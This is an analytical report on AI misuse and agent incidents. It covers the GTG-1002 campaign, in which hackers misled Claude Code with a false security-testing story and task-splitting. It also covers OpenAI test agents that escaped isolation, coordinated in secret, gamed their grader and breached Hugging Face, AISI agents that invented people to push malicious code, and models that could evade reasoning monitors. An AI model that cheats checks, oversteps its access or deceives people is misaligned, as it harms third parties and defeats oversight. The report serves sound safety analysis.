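A developer can also measure a model's worst-case risk before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by training a copy to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace and colleagues at the company, reports that this copy was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High" in both areas. In biology, it was at most slightly better than existing open models. These results support the decision to release gpt-oss. But comparing a new model with existing ones can hide a growing total danger, as the CJS scale's moving baseline can.

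Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open models, became more cautious about releases in autumn 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models before releasing them, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. In August, Z.ai had warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. Only Alibaba's measure keeps classifiers and bans in force, but it gives up the benefits of openness. Reducing a model's abilities protects people only as long as users can't cheaply train them back in. AISI wrote in July that no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

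The Chinese companies were responding partly to their own government. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Its draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. If the ministry adopts and enforces the rule, the gap between open and closed models may widen, and safeguards on closed models would then provide protection for longer, although people would still have the models they have already downloaded.

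## A state-linked hacking campaign run with Claude, and later attacks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to break into computer networks in several countries. It calls the group GTG-1002 ("GTG" stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people who abuse AI) and says that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins, but some coverage, such as CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, instead gives 30 as the number of organisations breached.

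### How the hackers misled the model

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Security firms attack their clients' networks with permission, so the story was plausible, and Claude couldn't check whether a client had agreed. The hackers had also built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate by themselves and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

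This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a request often doesn't contain the information a model needs to recognise harm. Anthropic had more of that information than the model did, because it could see the pattern of requests over several days, including peaks when the group sent several a second.

Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but gives little more detail. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), republished from the New York Times, says the company did not disclose how it learned of the campaign. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly the monitoring worked. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

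Some break-ins had succeeded before the attack was stopped, and Anthropic found signs that the hackers had handed their access to other teams. It is therefore too generous to say that the attack was ultimately prevented, as Anthropic did according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder who already has a victim's passwords. But the monitoring did let Anthropic warn the victims. AISI's "time to jailbreak" doesn't measure this benefit, because it covers only the time a tester takes to get past the safeguards.

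### What the model did and what people did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting stolen data, while a person spent five to 20 minutes.

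If we match the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other, people supplied only about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples:

2 minutes / (60 + 2) minutes ≈ 3%

20 minutes / (360 + 20) minutes ≈ 5%

Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20% of total effort, so it must be counting something other than time or including work that the examples leave out. It says it looked at the pace and volume of requests but gives no formula.

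The 80 to 90% also covers only the attacks themselves. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude did 85 of the 100 hours of work on the attacks, and that people spent 200 hours building the framework. Claude's share of the whole project would be 85/300, or about 28%. If the group used the framework for ten times as many attacks, that share would rise to 850/1,200, or about 71%. A group like this needs skilled people mainly at the start, and each further victim takes little extra human work. Klein thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

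Claude's mistakes slowed the hackers, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Marcus's complaint about unreliable models applied here, but human checking made up for the errors often enough for several attacks to succeed.

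### Doubts about the evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that other organisations can search for on their own systems. He also said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Heise online reports that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated.

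Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This helps those organisations defend themselves, but it doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account. Anthropic also didn't name the targets, so reporters couldn't ask them what had happened.

Anthropic largely agrees with Beaumont about the tools. Its report says the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security software and wrote little of their own malware. It claims that AI let a few people run many attacks at once. Easterly's question is harder to answer, because hackers also used automated tools before language models existed. A good answer would require comparing this group with equally skilled hackers who had the same tools but no AI, and real attacks have no such comparison group.

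Anthropic could have published more of the prompts and failures, as Easterly wanted, but other people might have learned from the prompts how to mislead the model. Letting independent investigators examine them in confidence would avoid most of that risk.

It is reasonable to suspect marketing, since Anthropic sells AI and recommends using it for defence in the report. But the company also admits there that its safeguards failed and that Claude made things up, which would be unusual in marketing. The basic account seems credible, but the exact percentages and the claim that this was the first documented attack of its kind deserve more caution.

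### Who was responsible

Klein said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence because they are easy to fake. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

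China rejected the accusation. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said China opposes hacking. A government would probably say this whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is little evidence either way. Anthropic has "high confidence" in its attribution, but the public evidence isn't strong enough for others to be as confident.

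Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to the US government. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the alternatives, since open-weight models were well behind closed ones at hacking in 2025.

### Hackers who followed

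In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic says that criminals and individual activists now work in much the same way as GTG-1002. The table compares that campaign with three of the later ones.

| Who was responsible, according to Anthropic | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese state-sponsored group (GTG-1002) | About 30 | "A handful" of confirmed break-ins |
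| Russian-speaking group, probably linked to the state | More than 20 | Email records from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Student data; citizens' addresses from a Southeast Asian agency; access to a retailer's systems |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Access to at least 14 organisations, including data on party donors and members |

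The activist, working alone, got into a third of the targets. The report covers only selected cases, so this doesn't show that lone activists usually do so well.

Outsiders can check more of this report than of the first one, because Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several cases and Microsoft had described one of the Russian-speaking group's methods in July. Beaumont's point about existing detections is less reassuring in that group's case, because its AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote it until it no longer was.

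Even so, Anthropic says that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. The share of the work done by AI is therefore a poor measure of the damage an attack does.

None of the hacking cases involved Claude Fable 5 or a Mythos model. This fits Anthropic's claim that these models have stronger safeguards, but Fable 5 had been available for only about two months when the report's coverage ended in August. Anthropic could also have missed some misuse.

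### What happens after a refusal or a ban

A test usually ends when the tester succeeds or runs out of time, but real attackers can come back the next day with a new account or a different story. One Iranian user made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces over several sessions. Testing only the direct requests would have shown a 90% refusal rate and missed the method that worked better for the user.

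A group in northern Yemen used the same approach while developing software for guided rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

Biology provides the best example of a user returning after a ban. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a worrying request for help with a research grant. The company's staff investigated and found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the service, with Claude writing much of the code, so that biology questions Claude would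 probably refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

FAR.AI's results had suggested that people would move to whichever model had the weakest safeguards, and this operator automated the switch. Anthropic's safeguards blocked some requests to Claude, but they couldn't stop a competitor's model from answering them. The scientists kept using Claude for less sensitive work, and it helped edit the results of the research that had prompted the investigation.

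Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in what it considers adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In two of the five cases, Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concludes that it can safely offer its models' most powerful biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

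Account checks also fail when attackers use somebody else's account. For a month, the French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude, so the requests appeared to come from the customers who owned them. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

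Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse, or roughly 16 a week. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Monitoring therefore catches a lot of misuse after other safeguards have failed or attackers have tested them, but the total doesn't show what share it catches. The total may also overstate the number of people involved, since some people open new accounts after a ban.

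### The attack on Britain's welfare department

On the evening of Thursday, 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion and took many online services down as a precaution. By Saturday, it had confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access, according to *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Payments continued. The online service for universal credit, a major benefit, returned after six days, but the services for pensions and personal independence payments were still down on 2 December, according to *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

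The claim that AI was involved comes mainly from Andy Burnham, the prime minister. On 30 November he told MPs that the attackers' speed and actions pointed to AI. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that his office was more cautious that day, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools.

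Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, the AI tools they used or how they got in. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) says it is also unknown which agency made the assessment, and whether AI helped human hackers or an agent carried out the intrusion itself. There is no public evidence that anyone bypassed a chatbot's safeguards. The department says it has found no evidence of lost customer data, although some of the affected systems held personal information.

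Speed is real but limited evidence of AI, because ordinary hacking software is fast too. Suppose that half of all such attacks use AI, and that 90% of those look unusually fast, compared with 30% of the rest. The share of fast attacks that use AI is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

These numbers are invented, but they show how an attack's speed could make AI involvement likely without confirming it. Investigators may have better evidence that they haven't released.

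The government's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), it said the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and had no abilities that ordinary hackers lack, but that their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This agrees with what Anthropic found in its own cases and makes Burnham's claim more plausible, but it doesn't show what happened at the DWP. Canada made a similar claim the same day about an attack on its own systems, and KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) points out that neither government has shown how AI was used.

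Burnham cited the attack to support his view that humans must always keep control of AI systems. If people directed the attack, as they did in most of Anthropic's cases, it is an example of misuse and weak evidence of AI escaping human control. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which acted without being asked, are much better evidence for that concern.

Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation, a review at the department and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government. If the attackers used a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT, its developer may have records that could confirm the investigators' account. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company will have those records, and investigators will rely largely on traces left in the department's systems.

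## AI agents that exceeded their limits without being asked

People directed most of the hacking described so far, but nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

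If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% took part. The share of agents that start something forbidden may therefore poorly predict how many will end up doing it.

Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's incident report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into an account on a second, unnamed service and into computing space that a customer rented from the cloud company Modal. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its own customers' data.

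About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. One of the Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied data from private datasets.

### What the agents were after

Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

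(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the marking program to check how they had got each answer, so they looked for ways to get past that check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. It classified this as the main motive of about 60 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and both are forms of cheating on a test. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

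OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had cheated and probed the surrounding systems more often as training went on. Some of these attempts had succeeded and earned rewards, which taught the model to make more of them.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One agent refused to take part, and another dropped a plan to email a researcher for access to data after a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulation. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR scanned about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so. At least 7% of the transcripts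 contained entries that agents had faked, all of them small experiments. METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people as well as the marking program.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

The earliest sign came on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach and tried to break through the block. Within days, other agents were leaving each other notes on a shared software service. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May.

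On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents in the hacking test and decided the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time how important the message board was. The agents built a new one on 8 July.

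Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. It made the link after an alert about a different group of agents, which had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI's monitoring had raised alarms, but the staff who investigated them did not see how serious the problem was.

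METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but almost everything it read dates from 7 July or later, so the account of the earlier warnings depends mostly on what OpenAI said. The investigators also had to let AI agents read most of the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR cannot rule out that they misled it. The basic facts are more certain because Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation.

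### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI had a similar incident two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into a simulated network. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers and given the agents internet access to download tools. In ten runs, agents used that access to take 19 separate actions against real people and organisations.

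Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Agents exceeded their limits in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with one of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 by the other five models. The runs were not independent, however. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The 21% is therefore a less reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would exceed its limits than the same figure from separate trials would be.

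In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert. It stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system watching the agents as they worked, so it learned of the activity through general security monitoring.

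It is debatable whether the agents broke any rule. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Still, few people would think that permission to download tools covers deceiving a stranger. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The instructions explain part of what happened, but some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

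Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. That is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that such incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI also has no model to sell, and its report is mostly about its own mistakes.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

AISI then used what it had learned to build a test. With the classifiers again switched off, it placed models in a simulated internet, where they could do no real damage, and counted how often they attacked software outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*.

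The simulation also addresses the objection that the instructions were unclear. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets elsewhere. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

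These percentages depend on a model's ability to complete an attack as well as its willingness to try. If two models each tried an attack in 40% of runs, and one succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the other in 15%, they would complete attacks in 30% and 6% of runs, almost the gap between Astra and Sol. But AISI says that Astra engaged in a range of forbidden activities more often than the older models, so ability is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-5.5's zero is still only weak evidence that it respects limits better.

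The main limitation, according to AISI, is that a model may behave differently when it notices that it is in a simulation. It might behave well because it recognises a test, or attack freely because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. In its earlier study, on the real internet, AISI could not establish when the agents recognised that their actions were real. The evidence from Hugging Face is clearer, because one agent, in its reasoning, called what it had found a "massive real" security breach.

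A separate AISI study tested whether explicitly telling models not to cheat is enough to stop them. All five models tried to get round the rules while searching for hidden information, according to Adevărul's *Modelele AI au încercat să păcălească sistemele de securitate*. Some looked for the answers online, and one tried to break into the testing system. When AISI asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The result shows that each model cheated at least once, but not how often. AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some cases, so its counts are minimums.

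### Breaches at other companies

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during the company's hacking tests. A misconfiguration had left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Meta and Google have disclosed breaches too. According to Help Net Security, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that were not public.

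### Missing safeguards and safeguards that failed

Agents at OpenAI escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. Newspapers tend to describe all these cases as escapes, but the word does not fit AISI's first study, in which the agents used access that the testers had deliberately left open.

| Case | Missing or switched off | In place but insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
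| Hugging Face breach | Hacking classifiers; the standing instructions and action reviews that products use | Isolation from the internet and from other agents; security alerts |
| AISI, real internet | Hacking classifiers; live monitoring; clear rules on internet use | The models' own training |
| Anthropic's tests | Classifiers and safety monitoring; isolation, because of a mistake | The models' own training |
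| AISI, simulated internet | Hacking classifiers | The models' own training; in some runs, explicit limits |

Training is the only safeguard that testers cannot simply switch off, and in all of these cases it failed to keep some agents within their limits. The cases provide much less evidence about classifiers, which were not running.

Alan Chan and his GovAI colleague Sam Manning argue that missing safeguards are a general problem inside AI companies. According to Gioino, Chan told reporters that companies often run unreleased models that have had little safety testing, without deploying internal safeguards. He suggested that this may have contributed to recent incidents but did not name one. OpenAI's report likewise says that research work often runs without the safeguards used in products.

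A company that wants to know how well a model can hack has to switch off the classifier that stops it from hacking. OpenAI's classifiers also interfered with METR's investigation of the breach, and METR had to ask for a version of Sol without them. The stronger complaint against OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI is that they removed one layer of protection without making sure that the others could replace it. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time and is adding live monitoring. OpenAI is tightening its isolation and will monitor the reasoning of its research models more closely.

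### What this means for public products

OpenAI says its product safeguards would have caught the Hugging Face attack. In preliminary experiments after the breach, the standard instructions and software of its programming agent, Codex, reduced the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. OpenAI also says a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. METR did not test these claims but thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

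A hundredfold reduction, applied evenly to the 700 attackers, would still leave seven, which is enough to be a concern. Seven agents could not have organised the same campaign, but a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the rest. OpenAI also tested its safeguards on an attack it already understood, and it only recommends the action review mode to its customers, so some of them may not use it.

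Public use is less risky than the test in some ways. Public agents normally get much less computing time for a task, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. Few customers run thousands of agents on impossible hacking problems. But ordinary work involves many smaller obstacles, such as a dead link or a missing permission, and the spreadsheet task in May shows that one of these can be enough to lead an agent to exceed its limits. A hacking classifier might not flag an agent that uses a colleague's password to get past such an obstacle.

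OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls when it browses the web or does office tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives figures from one simulation, in which Astra drew 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol drew 73. Astra's flagged actions included reading workplace messages with a login it had extracted and altering a script to bypass a safeguard. Astra also searched for passwords more often than Sol did.

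Astra can be safer than Sol on office tasks and more dangerous in AISI's simulation because the two tests measure different things. Most office tasks give agents little reason to attack anyone, while AISI chose a situation in which agents had already misbehaved. The office figure is the better guide to ordinary use, but at 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, a million tasks would still produce roughly 630 flags.

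OpenAI also reports that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their working notes, though so far mostly in tests where they were told to try.

### Counting incidents among users

AISI said in its incident report that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. That concerns attacks on outsiders. Users are more likely to meet smaller failures, such as an agent that deletes a file or makes a purchase without permission, and a study backed by AISI has counted nearly 700 reported incidents among users. (The similarity to the 700 agents at Hugging Face is a coincidence.)

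A count of reports is useful evidence that something happens outside laboratories, but it can't show how often. It depends on three quantities:

reports = tasks × share in which the agent oversteps × share of those that someone reports.

If people gave agents twice as many tasks and became three times as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would rise sixfold even if the agents behaved no worse. News coverage of a case like the Hugging Face one could easily have that effect.

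The total could be too low or too high. Many users never check what an agent did, and AISI's cheating study suggests that asking the agent is unreliable. If people reported one incident in a hundred, 700 reports would mean 70,000 incidents. But a user may have given permission without realising it, or may mistake an ordinary software fault for disobedience. An outsider who sees only the user's account often can't distinguish these cases from real disobedience.

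Two accurate studies of the same events could also publish very different totals if they counted different things. AISI's first study could be reported as 19 actions, ten runs or one incident, and the breach at Hugging Face as 700 attackers or one attack.

User reports don't show how often agents exceed their limits, but AI companies could estimate this much better from their own records. They could have independent reviewers check a random sample of agents' tasks against what each user had allowed, then publish the share in which the agent overstepped. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the rate is falling.

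## How quickly models are released, and who can hold them back

Reviewers who repeated that check for every new model would have little time between checks. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the lead on its general index of ability between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

New models reach the public more often than the lead changes, because many releases never take the lead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little under two months after the GPT-5.6 family, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists safety documents for smaller changes in between, including GPT-6.1 Terra, a new image generator and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Any update can change what a model refuses, so a jailbreak test from September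 may describe a product that customers no longer use in November.

Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that rivals had already overtaken GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed GPT-6 Astra on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, and Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some coding tests. The new Astra, OpenAI's best model, ranked second on that index at launch with a score of 62, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and just ahead of Carbon at 60.

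Being overtaken affects how companies plan. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2025 and moved staff from other projects to speed up development, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 AI model with improved capabilities*. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, he said Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. Companies may therefore overestimate the harm from being a few weeks behind a rival.

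Companies still have an incentive to hurry. Suppose a company expects its next model to lead for seven weeks, until a rival's release on a fixed date. Two more weeks of testing would shorten that lead by 2/7, or about 29%. If every company took the same two extra weeks, each would keep its full lead, which is the main reason to coordinate a delay.

### The time allowed for testing

There is little public evidence on how long testers get. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI employees worried about the speed of releases and lacked the time to finish tests properly. The same article notes that safety reports on new models often appeared months late or not at all, and that xAI had missed its own deadline for a safety report. This evidence is second-hand and a year and a half old, and OpenAI has changed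 its procedures a good deal since then.

In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy, and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model before release (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later. Testers may have had access before the announcement, but developers often change safeguards until the last moment, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, so testers could have had much less time with the final version.

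Some outside testing happens after a product's public release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, to learn how the system worked. CAISI then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Its experts combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and about half the time they could take control of the computer the agent was using. They had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and saw the danger only after further analysis, which a tester with less time might not have done.

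More capable models also take longer to test. AISI has found that giving an agent more computing time changes how capable it appears, so a short test can underestimate it. In AISI's hardest hacking test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take about three weeks in sequence, or less than two days in parallel, and people would then have to work out what the agent had done.

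Extra testing time helps little if testers repeat the same tests. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, published 25 days after the launch, Astra attacked off-limits targets in more than a quarter of runs. Running OpenAI's test for another month would probably not have revealed this, but giving a second team time to design a different test might have.

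### Five decisions about release

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Reason | What the public did not get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Selected organisations only | Anthropic | Skill at finding software flaws | The whole model |
| GPT-5.6 (June and July) | Approved partners first, then the public | OpenAI, at the White House's request | "Advanced capabilities" | At first, the whole model |
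| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Public release with limits | OpenAI | "Critical" rating for hacking | Advanced security work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Shelved | OpenAI | Poor results on honesty and staying within limits | The whole model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Public release with limits | OpenAI | "Critical" rating for hacking | Security tools with fewer restrictions |

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview after claiming that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some decades old. The partners in Project Glasswing could use the model to find and fix such flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave Anthropic's caution some outside support, finding a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.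 The restriction kept this level of ability from the public for only about nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards.

According to Gold, the White House asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. The stated reason, "advanced capabilities", is vague, because a company can't tell from it which result would trigger the next request or what would end the restriction. OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process "the long-term default". It was technically free to refuse, but the order against Fable 5 that month gave it a good reason to comply.

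The decision on GPT-6 Astra had the clearest published test. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web programs. These flaws had been disclosed between June and August. Astra far outperformed Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

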